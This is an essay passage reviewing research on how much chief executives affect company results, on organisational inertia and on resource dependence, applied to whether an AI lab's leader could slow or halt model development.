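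Fitza measured the CEO effect in the usual way and got 17.7%. He then kept the list of companies, industries and chief executives but replaced every return on assets with a random number. Chief executives could have no influence on these numbers, so the CEO effect should have been zero, but over 100 trials it averaged 13.3%. He subtracted the top of the range for random data, 13.8%, from the 17.7%. That left only 3.9% that he could clearly distinguish from chance, or 5% by a slightly more generous calculation.

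Quigley and Graffin repeated Fitza's test and got similar figures, 18% in real data and 11% in random data. Their random figure was lower than Fitza's mainly because they left out chief executives who had served a single year, whose one result the method matches perfectly. But they disagreed with Fitza's interpretation, arguing that the method wrongly attributes less noise to chief executives in real data because real data, unlike Fitza's random data, are not all noise.

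In Quigley and Graffin's random data, chief executives accounted for about 13 points of variance for every 100 left unexplained. In their real data, 44.4% of the variance was unexplained. At the same rate, luck would account for about six of the 18 points in the CEO effect, but Fitza's subtraction removes more than twice that many. A standard correction for the number of variables in a model gives nearly the same answer as this estimate, leaving a CEO effect of 13% in the real data and none in the random data.

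Quigley and Graffin also used multilevel modelling. The older method calculates an average for each chief executive and counts all the variation between these averages as the CEO effect. A multilevel model estimates how much the averages would vary from yearly noise alone, and attributes only the variation beyond that to chief executives. With this method, they found a CEO effect of 21.8% in real data and 0.1% in random data.

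In this model, the 21.8% share of variance attributed to chief executives corresponds to a standard deviation across chief executives of about 3.7 percentage points of return on assets, in a sample of companies that earned about 4.6% on average. The share can sound smaller than these differences because variance is measured in squared units.

By the same rough estimate, luck would account for about two of the 4.1 points in the early period and six of the 16.2 in the late one. Noisier results therefore inflated the rise since 1950, but most of it remains after subtracting luck.

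In his reply, *How much do CEOs really matter?* (2017), Fitza changed his assumptions about luck. His original random numbers were independent of one another, so a lucky year didn't make the next one any more likely to be lucky. Real luck can last for years. A new chief executive may launch a product that her predecessor developed and enjoy the profits for her whole tenure. Mary Barra inherited a recall of faulty ignition switches when she took over General Motors. As Quigley and Graffin had conceded, a multilevel model can't separate luck that starts and ends with a chief executive's tenure from the chief executive's own effect. Under assumptions he considered more realistic, Fitza found the effect of chief executives almost indistinguishable from chance, whichever method he used.

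Lasting luck that is unrelated to talent makes leaders look more different from one another than they are. Quigley and Graffin had already argued that such luck should cancel out, since it can hide a leader's talent as easily as exaggerate it. That would be true of an average, but the CEO effect is a share of variance. Suppose one leader adds two points to her company's return and another takes two away, so that the mean of the squares is four. If each also has an equal chance of one point of good or bad luck, the possible results are 3, 1, −1 and −3, and the mean of their squares is five.

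Rönkkö, Maheshwaree and Schmidt's *The CEO effect and performance variation over time* (2023) is the best attempt so far to settle the matter. They used a multilevel model in which a company's good and bad years can carry over into the following ones. They call the recent findings of a much larger CEO effect spurious, but also consider it unwarranted to say that the effect is nearly indistinguishable from chance. That leaves a real but uncertain effect, and I would not rely on any single percentage.

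### Predicting results the model has not seen

All these studies describe data the researchers already had, and a flexible enough model will find patterns in any data. A stricter test is to build the model on some of the data and use it to predict the rest. Shimao, Kim and colleagues (2025) did this in *Revisiting the CEO Effect Through a Machine Learning Lens*, using data on 1,245 companies and 1,779 chief executives over 20 years. They first predicted performance from information about the company, then checked whether adding information about the chief executive improved the predictions. They found no substantive gain, and nearly 100 variants of the model gave consistent results.

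This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use the CEO effect to choose a leader or set her pay, but it is weaker evidence that leaders are powerless. If the information about a company includes its recent results, it already reflects much of what the current chief executive has done. A leader could also change her company greatly in ways that no one could have predicted from her record.

*Contextualized CEO Effect*, a study presented at the business school CEIBS, instead attributes the problem to the data, because tables of ages, degrees and job titles leave out most of what matters about a person. The study uses written biographies of chief executives and descriptions of their companies, which software converts into numbers for a neural network. Adding the text raised the share of variation that the network could predict in new data by 3.54 percentage points. The gain is modest,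 and some of it may come from the company descriptions.

### Illness, death and replacement

Companies do not choose their leaders at random. A board that wants to cut costs hires a cost-cutter, and if costs then fall, a statistical estimate of her effect will include a decision the board made before she arrived. To avoid this problem, researchers look for events that change who is in charge, or how much the chief executive can work, for reasons unrelated to the company.

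*Evaluating the Impact of The Boss* (Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon, 2012) compares companies' performance in years when their chief executive was in hospital with their performance in other years. Danish authorities record every public hospital stay and the name of every company's chief executive, which allowed the economists to match the records for 8,798 companies between 1995 and 2007. A ten-day stay reduced operating profitability by 4%. Stays of under five days had no significant effect, and neither did the hospitalisation of other senior managers.

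A chief executive might fall ill because the company is already doing badly. To deal with this, the economists used the diagnosis to predict long stays, based on how often each condition leads to one across Denmark. Those national rates do not depend on how any one company is doing. Among the chief executives in the sample, about a third of hospital stays for tumours lasted ten days or more, compared with 8% of those for urinary and genital conditions. The losses appeared in this test too. The published version, *Do CEOs Matter?* (Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon, 2020), reports larger effects for younger chief executives, in growing and family-controlled companies, and in industries that depend on skilled people.

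This is probably the best evidence that chief executives do something useful. But the companies were medium-sized, with average sales of about $25 million, and a large corporation may have more people who can stand in. A hospital stay also temporarily interrupts a chief executive's work without changing her goals, so the evidence shows that a company does worse without her attention but doesn't show that it would follow her in a new direction.

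Studies of exogenous departures come closer to answering that question. In these departures, a chief executive leaves for reasons unrelated to the company's condition, such as death, illness or retirement at the normal age. If leaders impose their own preferences, a company's policies should change unusually often after such a departure, because the successor will have different preferences. Fee, Hadlock and Pierce (2013), in *Managers with and without Style*, found no such pattern in a large sample of American companies. Policies did change more than usual after other departures, such as dismissals, and the changes were larger when the board probably had more candidates to choose from.

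The most likely explanation is that boards choose a new direction and a person to suit it at the same time. The new leader may well matter, since the board needs someone with the right approach to make the change, but she is partly carrying out the board's decision. When a chief executive dies or retires and the board is happy with the company's course, it can look for a successor who will stay on it. These findings are therefore weaker evidence of what a leader could do if she changed her own mind in office.

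Marianne Bertrand and Antoinette Schoar had attributed more influence to managers in 2003, after following people who moved between companies. If a manager borrows heavily at one company and then at another, the habit seems to be the manager's own. They found that such personal styles explained a significant part of the differences in how companies invest, raise money and organise themselves. Bennedsen and colleagues point out that the second company may have hired the manager because it wanted to borrow. Fee and colleagues concluded that styles do not transfer between employers.

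The method may also be statistically unreliable, because few people lead two large companies and it uses a separate variable for every manager in this small sample. Jarosiewicz and Ross, whose replication of the 2003 study appeared in 2023, warned that this can produce statistically significant effects that are only artefacts. Wernicke and colleagues, who share this concern, had only 48 chief executives who had moved between companies when they applied the method to their own data.

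In *CEOs and Firm Performance*, Koren, Orban and colleagues (2025) used data on every company and chief executive in Hungary from 1992 to 2022. To separate leadership from luck, they added fictional changes of chief executive to the data for companies where the same person had stayed in charge. Any improvement after a fictional change must be noise, so they used it to correct the figures for real changes. After the correction, a better chief executive raised a company's performance by 3% and a worse one lowered it by 2%.

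These differences are much smaller than the older studies suggest, though most companies in any country are small and few resemble a multinational. Koren and colleagues also assume that owners make the strategic decisions and chief executives run operations. That assumption matters as much to the question of control as the result does, because under it the owners would be the ones to decide whether to leave a market or stop a line of research.

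According to *CEO Behavior and Firm Performance*, a new chief executive takes three years to make a difference. The average tenure is about four years, so many leaders would be close to leaving by the time their work showed in the accounts.

### Room to act

In 1987 Donald Hambrick and Sydney Finkelstein proposed a way to reconcile scholars who thought leaders shaped companies with those who thought inertia and outside pressure left leaders little to decide. They suggested that each view could be right about some companies. They used the term managerial discretion for the range of actions that are open to a leader and that the people whose support the company needs will tolerate.

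Discretion depends on the company's surroundings, the company itself and the leader's character. The head of an electricity utility has little discretion if a regulator sets her prices. The head of a company with spare cash has more options than the head of an indebted one. A leader who never thinks of selling a division will not sell it, even if her board would agree.

The CEO effect varies between industries, partly because some industries leave a chief executive more choices than others. Lieberson and O'Connor found that it was larger in industries that advertise heavily than in those that sell commodities, and in fast-growing industries than in slow ones. A copper producer sells the same metal as its rivals at the world price, while a cosmetics company can decide what its brand stands for. A leader in a growing company has new money and posts to hand out, so she can favour one project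 without taking from another.

Quigley and Hambrick report that Crossland and Hambrick found a far greater CEO effect in the United States than in Japan. Crossland and Hambrick attributed the gap to cultural differences in how much freedom people allow individuals and how much uncertainty and risk they accept. A Japanese chief executive may have the same formal powers as an American one and still find that colleagues expect her to win their agreement before she acts.

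Wernicke and colleagues tested the idea on ratings of how companies treat their employees, communities and the environment. In industries that earlier researchers had scored as high in discretion, chief executives explained 32.7% of the variance in the ratings, and they still explained 27% in low-discretion industries. The gap was similar between companies whose leaders had inherited plenty of spare resources and those whose leaders had inherited few. Both differences are in the predicted direction but modest.

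Discretion can also change quickly. Kleindienst, Haj Youssef and colleagues found in *Does the CEO effect differ in times of crisis?* that the CEO effect on American companies' accounting results fell during the 2008 financial crisis, while the effect on their stock-market performance rose.

### Discretion in an AI lab

There are too few AI labs to calculate a meaningful CEO effect for them, and a standard study would have to exclude Anthropic because it has had only one chief executive. But the research gives some idea of how much discretion the labs' leaders have.

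Several features of an AI lab should increase its chief executive's influence. The industry is growing fast and depends on skilled people, and in Denmark chief executives mattered more under both conditions. The products are new, so a leader can choose between selling to consumers, programmers or governments with no established practice to follow. *Managerial Style and Attention*, by Dessein and Santos, offers a theory of why such choices might depend heavily on the person. In a complex environment, managers can't attend to everything, so they concentrate on what they know best. Small differences in expertise can then lead companies in very different directions.

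Ownership and reputation can give a chief executive still more discretion. Musk needs very few people's permission at SpaceX, and a founder whom employees joined to follow can ask more of them than a hired manager could. Discretion also depends on which options the leader thinks of. Someone who has spent years thinking about the dangers of AI will at least consider a slowdown, which might never occur to a conventional executive.

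Other features of AI labs narrow a chief executive's freedom to act. A lab's most valuable employees can find work elsewhere within days, as OpenAI's board discovered in 2023, so what they will tolerate matters more than it would if they were easier to replace. Investors and chip suppliers can limit a chief executive in a similar way. Raising billions gives a lab much less freedom if it has already promised the money to suppliers. The head of a division such as Google DeepMind is also limited by what superiors will tolerate, and they have the whole corporation to consider.

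In *Contextualized CEO Effect*, information about leaders and their companies improved predictions more in heavily regulated industries, even though in theory rules reduce leaders' discretion and so should make them matter less. This may be because handling risk is a large part of the job in those industries. If governments regulate AI more strictly, the person in charge of a lab could become more important to its results while having fewer options.

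Discretion over one decision does not imply discretion over another. An AI chief executive may be free to choose among many ways to grow because staff, investors and suppliers expect to gain from all of them, but they may not tolerate a decision to stop growing. A slowdown would also reduce her freedom, since she would have less new money to keep their support. The features that make an AI lab look like a high-discretion company are therefore poor evidence that its leader could stop its growth.

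### Profit and direction

Most of this research measures chief executives' effect on profit, but a lab's leader who wanted to leave the AI race would need to change the company's direction. A study of return on assets would show no effect if a chief executive moved her company from one market to another and earned the same return.

Wernicke and colleagues come closer, because a company decides for itself how far to go beyond its legal duties. They attributed about 30% of the variance in social-responsibility ratings to chief executives, and 26.9% among leaders who took over after exogenous departures. Other methods gave between 6.8% and 22.3%. These figures suggest that leaders influence conduct as well as profit. But a company can improve its ratings with a recycling scheme or a better parental-leave policy without changing its main business, whereas pausing the development of new models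 would interrupt an AI lab's.

Fee and colleagues, by contrast, found that the companies they studied made no unusual changes to their investment and financing after losing a chief executive by chance. Both results could be true if chief executives have more freedom over inexpensive decisions than over those that commit most of a company's money.

Variance decomposition also detects leaders' influence only when leaders differ, and better data would not change this. Suppose the heads of five AI labs each have complete control, and all five choose to build larger models every year. Their choices would show up as an industry trend, and the estimated CEO effect on the pace of development would be zero. The estimate would also be zero if all five agreed to slow down and their companies did so.

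## Why companies keep doing what they already do

The AI labs may all build larger models every year because their leaders want to, but the labs may also be hard to change whatever their leaders want. In 1984 the sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman argued that most organisations are hard to change, and that those that survive tend to be harder to change than those that close. They called this structural inertia, an organisation's tendency to change its core features more slowly than its surroundings change. A company can therefore change a good deal and still be inert if its market changes faster.

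The theory belongs to organizational ecology, which studies populations of organisations with some of the methods biologists use on animal populations. In *Theory and Research in Organizational Ecology*, Singh and Lumsden (1990) summarise the field's classical claim that existing organisations resist change, so an industry changes mostly because old organisations close and new ones open. On this view, shopping moved online mainly because online shops opened and high-street shops closed, and much less because existing shops became online ones.

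### Why survivors resist change

*Organizational Inertia and Momentum* (Kelly and Amburgey, 1991) tests an argument by Hannan and Freeman, which starts from two things that organisations do better than looser groups of people. They deliver what they promised, on time and at the expected quality (reliability), and they can show afterwards how they used their resources and why (accountability). Customers, investors and staff may value reliability above efficiency. Eastern Air Lines, for example, guaranteed a seat to everyone who turned up for its shuttle, and in June 1961 it flew an extra aircraft for one passenger who did not fit on the scheduled one. The airline lost money on the trip but gained more from the publicity. Accountability matters most when a product is risky. A hospital, for example, has to show that licensed doctors followed accepted procedures, whether or not the patient recovered.

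To perform consistently, an organisation needs to keep the same jobs, procedures and lines of command even as people come and go. It does this by writing down its goals and standardising its work. But a procedure that continues after half the staff leave can also continue under a new manager who dislikes it, and the people whose positions depend on it have reason to defend it.

If customers and investors favour reliable organisations, and reliable organisations resist change, then the organisations that survive will tend to be the ones that resist change, even if nobody wants that result.

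Several predictions follow. Older organisations should change less because they have had more time to settle into their procedures, and larger ones because they rely more on formal controls. An organisation that changes its core should be more likely to fail, since it will be less reliable for a while. This risk should be greatest in complex organisations, where the disruption lasts longest.

### What counts as the core

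Hannan and Freeman listed four core features of an organisation: its stated goals, forms of authority, core technology and marketing strategy. They counted equipment and staff skills as part of technology, and defined marketing strategy as the kinds of customers an organisation serves and how it attracts resources. Other features are peripheral, and a company can usually enter a joint venture or buy a similar rival without endangering itself.

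In an AI race, each lab moves faster than it would choose to because others may get ahead. A lab that left the race for good would have to change its core technology, since its chips and its researchers' skills serve to train better models. It would probably have to change its marketing strategy too, because customers who pay for the best model would leave. Its stated goals might stay the same. OpenAI's mission, for example, is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, which does not strictly require OpenAI to build it. The lab's forms of authority could also stay the same, unless leaving the race put outside inspectors in charge of what it may train. A pause of a few months would not have to change any of these four features.

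Scholars disagree about whether the chief executive belongs to an organisation's core. In a study of voluntary organisations, Jitendra Singh, David Tucker and Robert House treated a change of chief executive as peripheral and found that it was associated with a lower risk of failure. In *The Causes and Consequences of Organizational Change*, Beck, Brüderl and Woywode (2002) treated it as a core change and found that, among new businesses in and around Munich, replacing the head lowered annual employment growth by about ten percentage points. But nearly all of these businesses started with fewer than ten people, so the head was a large part of the workforce. For big companies, the peripheral view fits better with Fee and colleagues' finding that policies did not change unusually often after a chief executive left by chance.

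Hannan later gave up the fixed list. In *Cascading Organizational Change*, Hannan, Pólos and Carroll call the restriction to four core features unfounded and note that researchers had classed a very wide variety of things as core. This freedom to choose what counts as core makes the theory harder to test, because a researcher who finds that a change was harmless can always call it peripheral.

They propose looking instead at how many further changes one change sets off. When General Motors adopted a decentralised structure in 1920, its executive Alfred Sloan found that product policy, financial policy and the means of coordination all had to change to fit. Each adjustment can break a rule elsewhere and require another. In their model, a company spends more total time reorganising when its units are more tightly connected and when each responds more slowly. Meanwhile, the company misses opportunities,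 which drains its resources and makes it more likely to fail.

By this standard, permanently ending large training runs would be a core change at an AI lab. The sales staff may have promised customers the next model, other staff will have ordered chips for it, and researchers will have planned experiments that need it. A leader could give the order in a sentence, but people across the company would then have to rewrite their plans.

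### Routines and momentum

The economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter explained in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982) how a company can keep doing the same things without anyone insisting on it. Much of what a company does consists of routines, which are regular ways of hiring people, ordering supplies or deciding how much to spend on research. Nelson and Winter compared routines to genes because both persist and shape behaviour. Routines are preserved mainly through use, since much of the knowledge they require is in employees' habits rather than in manuals. They also work as a truce between people who might otherwise fight over who does what, so a manager who changes one may restart an old quarrel.

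Written rules are the easiest part of this to observe. Beck and colleagues followed 246 personnel rules at a German bank from the end of 1970 to 1988. The bank never changed 103 of them, more than two-fifths. It changed the others 655 times, or between four and five times each on average. The total number of changes alone would therefore give a misleading impression of constant reform.

Companies also have routines for changing, and they tend to repeat the kinds of change they have already made. This tendency is called momentum. A retailer that opens 50 shops a year changes all the time, and has people who are good at finding sites and hiring managers. If it keeps opening shops after its customers have moved online, it is inert despite this activity. Kelly and Amburgey suggest that inertia is high when organisations continue to extrapolate past trends after their surroundings have changed.

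Most of an AI lab's routines are of this type. Its staff gather data, train a model, test it, release it and start on the next one. Their speed at this is weak evidence of whether the lab could do something else.

### American airlines before and after deregulation

Kelly and Amburgey tested these ideas on American airlines over the period from June 1962 to June 1985. Airlines seemed suited to a study of inertia because passengers care a great deal about reliability and accountability. The airlines' environment also changed abruptly in October 1978, when Congress removed controls that had let a federal board decide since 1938 which airlines could enter or leave the market and what they could charge.

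The government had certified 178 airlines by 1985, and there was enough data to study 136 of them. Of the four core features, Kelly and Amburgey examined only marketing strategy, and they counted four kinds of change in it. An airline could go from carrying one product to carrying several, such as passengers, mail and heavy freight, or it could go back to one. It could also diversify by buying other businesses, or become less diversified by selling all its subsidiaries or all those of one type.

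They modelled the rate at which an airline made each change as *r*(*t*) = exp(*BX*), where *X* is the airline's characteristics at time *t*, including its age, size and past changes, and *B* is the weight of each. A positive weight makes the change more likely at any given moment, and a negative weight less likely. The table shows the results from the version of the model that includes past changes.

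| Change in strategy | Cases | After deregulation | In older airlines | In larger airlines | After the same change before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From several products to one | 20 | No clear difference | Less likely | No clear difference | More likely |
| From one product to several | 25 | No clear difference | No clear difference | Less likely | More likely |
| Selling subsidiaries | 10 | Less likely | No clear difference | No clear difference | More likely |
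| Diversifying | 34 | Less likely | Less likely | No clear difference | More likely |

Kelly and Amburgey had expected deregulation to prompt more changes of strategy, and they count its failure to do so as evidence against the theory. That is debatable, because if an industry's rules change overnight and most of its companies keep the same strategy, they look inert by Hannan and Freeman's own definition. But airlines were also changing in ways Kelly and Amburgey did not count. After 1978 the airlines introduced complicated fares, frequent-flyer programmes and lower pay scales for new staff, and rearranged their routes around hubs. Kelly and Amburgey think deregulation gave airlines so much room to grow in flying that they lost interest in owning other businesses.

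Age had the predicted effect on two of the four changes, and size on only one. Past changes had much more consistent effects. An airline that had made a particular change was more likely to make it again and usually less likely to make a different one. Diversification was an exception because it also made both product changes more likely.

In the product data, though, this momentum consisted of airlines switching back and forth between one product and several. An airline that had added freight to its passenger service could not make the same change again until it had gone back to one product. When an airline bought or sold other businesses, it could take two steps in the same direction, for example by buying a related business and later an unrelated one.

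The clearest result against the theory is that none of the four changes had a significant effect on an airline's risk of failure. During the study 62 airlines failed, either by closing or by merging into a new owner. Larger airlines failed less often. Kelly and Amburgey suggest that organisations with experience of change may develop routines for handling it, which would let them change and remain reliable. But the result on failure is based on 89 changes, and the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a fairly large increase or decrease in risk.

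### What other tests found

Studies of how age affects organisational change have produced different results. Singh, Tucker and Agnes Meinhard studied 389 voluntary organisations in Toronto between 1970 and 1982 and at first found that they changed more as they got older, contrary to the theory. Kelly and Amburgey report that result, but Singh and Lumsden add that it shifted once the researchers adjusted their model for the time since each organisation's last change. Core features, such as an organisation's sponsor, then changed less with age, while peripheral ones, such as its chief executive, changed more, as Hannan and Freeman would predict.

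Joel Baum found a less tidy pattern among day-care centres in Toronto, whose rate of strategic change peaked in what he called adolescence, fell, peaked again as they were becoming obsolete, and fell again. American semiconductor companies moved further from their original strategy the older they were. Among American health maintenance organisations, which provide medical care for a fixed fee, older ones took longer to convert from nonprofit to for-profit status. There may be no general law about age, but youth seems to have helped with that conversion, a version of which OpenAI has also been through.

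The evidence on survival is also mixed. Among the Toronto organisations, a new sponsor or a new service area raised the risk of failure, but new goals or a new structure did not. Heather Haveman studied savings and loan associations in California and found that three core changes raised the risk of failure while five had no clear relation to it. Hannan and colleagues nevertheless say that research generally supports the theory's basic insights, but this seems to overstate the support for the original prediction that core change is dangerous.

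Some of the inconsistency probably arises because change disrupts work for a while but may leave the company in a better position. Haveman, Russo and Meyer (2001), in *Organizational Environments in Flux*, argue that a sudden shift in a company's surroundings makes the new position more likely to be better, since the old routines have stopped working. A legal limit on the size of training runs would be a shift of this kind for an AI lab. It would remove much of the advantage of carrying on as before, an advantage that would remain if one chief executive slowed down alone.

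Beck and colleagues raise a more basic objection to the evidence for momentum. Imagine four newspapers that change printers zero, one, two and three times over the same period. Suppose that past changes have no effect on later ones, and that some newspapers are just more prone to change than others. A researcher who looks at newspapers that have already changed printers twice will see only the ones most prone to change, and these are the most likely to change again, so past changes will seem to cause further ones.

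To remove this effect, Beck and colleagues compared each organisation or rule only with itself at other times. They used the bank's rules, a manufacturer's quality rules, and records of how often Viennese newspapers between the wars changed their printer or the number of issues they published each week. The usual method gave a positive effect of past changes on further change in all four tests, though only two of the effects were statistically significant. With the new method, all four became negative. They concluded that organisations refine what they do, so each change leaves less need for another. The published version, *Momentum or deceleration*, concludes that deceleration, not repetitive momentum, governs change.

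But this correction introduces its own bias. Suppose a newspaper changed its printer once in ten years, at a random moment. The newspaper had made no earlier changes when it made this one, and it made none afterward. Comparing the newspaper only with itself will therefore make past change appear to prevent further change, even if it has no effect. The same bias would make change appear more likely as organizations age, a pattern Beck and colleagues found in all four tests. So the airlines' momentum may only show that some airlines were more prone to change than others, but there is no good evidence yet that change generally makes further change less likely.

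Hannan, Pòlos and Carroll (2004) also tried to settle by logic what the data had left open. *The evolution of inertia* proves that selection raises the median level of inertia over time in a closed population, meaning one that no new organisation can join. If flexible organisations close more often, the typical survivor will be more inert than the typical organisation was at the start, even if no organisation becomes more inert. In the same way, a school's average height would rise if the shortest pupils kept leaving. The effect is stronger when organisations are intricate and when it is hard to see how their parts are connected. The result depends on the theorem's assumptions. The most important is that change is dangerous, and the findings on survival are mixed on that point.

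### Are AI labs inert?

OpenAI looks like a counterexample to the idea that core changes are rare and dangerous. In the ten years or so after its founding in 2015, it changed all four features on Hannan and Freeman's list and grew enormously. It has changed its legal structure twice and reworded its mission. In 2019 its researchers were still training programs to play the video game Dota 2 and a robot hand to solve a Rubik's cube, but it later closed the robotics team and concentrated on language models. It used to publish research and now sells subscriptions to the public and to businesses.

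Hannan and Freeman's theory predicts that young organisations change more easily and large ones less easily. OpenAI was young, but the labs have become large very quickly, and the airline study found too weak an effect of size to say whether youth or size should matter more. OpenAI's survival is also poor evidence that its changes were safe. Beck and colleagues found no significant benefit from moving to bigger premises or raising more capital when they compared each Munich business with its own past. These changes had appeared to speed up growth because success had led to them. Enthusiastic investors may similarly have paid for OpenAI's reorganisations and covered the cost of any disruption.

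Inertia is better at predicting the direction in which the labs move. OpenAI's changes of legal form made it easier to raise money for larger models, and its new products brought in paying customers. It kept training more capable models after its board dismissed and reinstated Altman, and after most of its founders had left. In Kelly and Amburgey's terms, OpenAI keeps extrapolating a trend. They also found that one type of change seldom makes another easier. If that holds for AI labs, OpenAI's many reorganisations are no evidence that it could readily shrink or stop. But this record does not prove that the company is inert, because it would look the same if investors simply rewarded growth and OpenAI's staff could change the company's direction in a month.

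Selection explains little about the labs so far, because the industry is too young for failures to have removed the flexible ones. Very few leading labs have closed, and new ones have joined, including Anthropic in 2021 and xAI in 2023. If the labs resemble one another, it is more likely because they copy each other, hire the same people and face similar pressures.

The premise about reliability holds up better, although customers' expectations are unusual. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025, so many users complained that it restored the model for paying customers within days. But customers also expect each lab to release something better every few months. A lab that stopped releasing new models would therefore disappoint them, much as an airline would by cancelling its flights, while a lab that released models at a slower but predictable rate might not.

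Kelly and Amburgey advise managers that a series of small changes may work better than one major shift. They did not test this, but it fits how routines work. A chief executive who wanted to slow a lab down could lengthen the tests each model must pass before release, a procedure her staff already follow. This would be less likely to meet resistance than closing the training teams, but a successor could shorten the tests again just as easily.

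The length of a halt matters for the same reason. During a three-month pause, the staff would still remember how to run a large training job and could resume when told to, so inertia would make it hard for a leader to prolong the pause. After two years, many of the people who knew how would have left and the rest would have formed other habits. Inertia would then hinder a successor who wanted to restart, because the lab would have to rebuild its routines before rejoining the race.

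## How money and customers direct a company from outside and below

A company's routines explain how it keeps doing what it did last year, but someone still has to pay for the work. An AI lab needs chips, electricity, money and customers. Other companies control most of these and can ask for something in return.

In *The External Control of Organizations* (1978), Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik argued that much of what an organisation does follows from what it needs, because outsiders gain influence over it by supplying what it cannot do without. This is called resource dependence. *More than a Metaphor* (Wry, Cobb and Aldrich, 2013) stresses the book's point, mostly neglected by later scholars, that a company depends on several other organisations at once and that they often want incompatible things. A hospital's insurers may want shorter stays while its surgeons want more beds. Managers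 cannot satisfy everyone, so they have to keep the support of enough of these groups for the organisation to survive.

### What makes a supplier powerful

Pfeffer and Salancik took their idea of power from the sociologist Richard Emerson. In 1962 he defined the power of A over B as equal to B's dependence on A, or *P*ab = *D*ba. B depends on A if A controls something that B wants and cannot easily get elsewhere. A can also depend on B. *Resource Dependence Theory* (Davis and Cobb, 2009) gives the example of General Motors and Fisher Body. General Motors needed car bodies that only Fisher could make in volume, and Fisher needed General Motors because hardly any other company bought so many. A's advantage is the difference, *D*ba − *D*ab, so two companies can have great power over each other without either having an advantage.

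According to Jaquette's lecture notes, *Resource Dependence Theory Part I, Emerson's Theory of Power*, three things determine how dependent a company is on a supplier. The first is the importance of the resource. A company may use a great deal of it, as a carmaker uses steel, or be unable to work without it. Electricity is a small part of a law firm's costs, but the firm's work stops without it. Dependence also rises with the supplier's discretion over who gets the resource. An electricity company has little power over a law firm because it cannot simply refuse to sell to the firm. Finally, a company is more dependent if it has few alternatives.

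Managers can reduce their company's dependence on outsiders, and Davis and Cobb summarise the theory as advice to choose the least constraining way of doing so. The easiest way is to find a second supplier. A company can also grow so large that the government would not let it fail, join a trade association, or set up a joint venture with the supplier. It can put the supplier's representative on its board, giving up some independence for support. The most drastic option is to buy the supplier. If none of this works, the company can lobby to change the law. It can also manage appearances by hiding a controversial decision or blaming someone else for it.

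A company's dependence on outsiders also affects who rises within it. Pfeffer and Salancik predicted that power would go to the department that dealt best with the most pressing outside problem. If a drug company's main worry is its regulator, the people who know how to get a drug approved will win more arguments, and one of them may end up running the company.

They doubted that this person would then decide much. As Talking About Organizations' *Resource Dependence Perspective* explains, they thought people credited executives with too much of what happens to organisations, and that an executive's main purpose was symbolic. A chief executive can be useful to a company by taking the blame for a loss she could not have prevented. If the price of fuel doubles and an airline loses money, for example, replacing the chief executive shows investors that the board has done something, even though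 it does not lower the price of fuel.

This doesn't fit well with the rest of the book. Much of it lists ways managers can escape dependence, and someone has to choose among them. Pfeffer and Salancik also expected boards to appoint leaders who could cope with the company's most critical problems, which would be pointless if leaders served only as scapegoats. A more reasonable conclusion is that leaders have choices, but their suppliers and customers limit those choices.

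The evidence is favourable, but there is less of it than the book's fame suggests. Wry and colleagues examined 1,772 articles that cited it in 29 leading journals and found that the great majority mentioned it only in passing. Eighty-eight tested its arguments, with mostly supportive results. Research on boards was more mixed. Davis and Cobb point out that the early studies compared whole industries, which can mislead. Pfeffer and Salancik, for example, had reported a pattern in how often competitors shared directors, although American law has banned the practice since 1914. The statistics grouped companies so broadly that makers of drugs, soap and paint counted as competitors.

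Most of these tests were about mergers, alliances and boards. They show that companies try to manage their dependence, but few show what happens to a chief executive who defies the people her company depends on.

### How proposals reach the top

Outsiders may supply the money, but people inside the company choose which projects to spend it on, and the chief executive personally picks few of them. Joseph Bower of Harvard Business School followed investments through a large diversified company for *Managing the Resource Allocation Process* (1970). The resource allocation process is the chain of proposals, filters and rules through which money, staff and equipment reach projects.

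A proposal usually starts near the bottom. An engineer or product manager notices, for example, that a factory is running short of space, and works out what a new one would cost and earn. A middle manager then decides whether to back the proposal. Bower called this backing impetus, and most ideas fail for lack of it. The middle manager's reputation depends on recommending things that work, so he favours projects with customers already waiting. By the time a proposal reaches the top, it has a forecast, a budget and a sponsor with a good record. The executives, who know less about it than anyone who worked on it, seldom turn it down.

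Top executives have more influence over the rules that guide everyone else's choices. If a bank rewards its branch managers for new loans, it will receive many proposals for lending and few for checking whether borrowers can repay, even if nobody forbids the checks.

Christensen and Donovan (2008) call the outcome emergent strategy, the cumulative effect of everyday decisions by middle managers, engineers, salespeople and financial staff about what to do first. The people making these decisions usually see them as tactical. Bower and his colleague Clark Gilbert said in an interview quoted by Adam Smith, Esq., a blog about law firms, that a company's strategy is the combined result of its managers' choices about which ideas to propose and which of those to fund.

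This is one reason a leader finds it easier to stop a project than to redirect the company. She cannot approve a proposal that nobody has written, and her staff may not know how to write it.

### The disk drives nobody ordered

Christensen and Bower (1996), in *Customer power, strategic investment, and the failure of leading firms*, combined the two theories in a study of companies that made disk drives, which store a computer's data on spinning disks. From the 1970s the drives kept shrinking. Mainframes used 14-inch drives, minicomputers used 8-inch drives, desktop computers used 5.25-inch drives and portable computers used 3.5-inch drives. Each smaller design at first held less data than existing customers wanted and cost more per megabyte, but it took up less room.

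The leading companies were good at difficult technology when their existing customers wanted it. For example, they spent years and large sums on better recording heads. They failed with the smaller drives even though these were simpler to make, so they did not fail for lack of engineering skill.

Christensen (2016) reports in *The Innovator's Dilemma* that engineers at Seagate, the main producer of 5.25-inch drives, had working 3.5-inch prototypes in 1985, ahead of almost everyone else in the industry. The marketing staff showed them to the company's main customers, desktop computer makers, who had plenty of room in their machines and wanted more capacity. Marketing therefore forecast low sales, and senior managers shelved the project. Some former Seagate employees helped start Conner Peripherals, which sold small drives to makers of portable computers. Seagate did not ship its own 3.5-inch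 drives until 1988.

Christensen and Bower argue that projects like this one stall because companies put their resources into what powerful customers want. The customers for portable drives had no influence at Seagate because they did not yet buy from it. The capacity of small drives grew faster than the needs of desktop users. Within a few years, small drives were good enough for desktop computers too, and the companies that already made them entered that market.

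Bower and Christensen (1995) wrote that customers have extraordinary power over a company's investments, "although most managers like to think they are in control". This is a little unfair to Seagate's managers, who did make the decision. They could have insisted on the small drive, since the engineers already had one to build, but they had no reason to because all their information came from people who did not want it.

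The leaders of another disk-drive company, Quantum, avoided this problem and changed the company's direction by setting up an organisation that depended on different customers. They put the 3.5-inch drive into a separate business with its own managers, of which Quantum owned 80%. When sales of its older drives collapsed, Quantum bought the rest of the new business and put the people who ran it in charge of the whole company.

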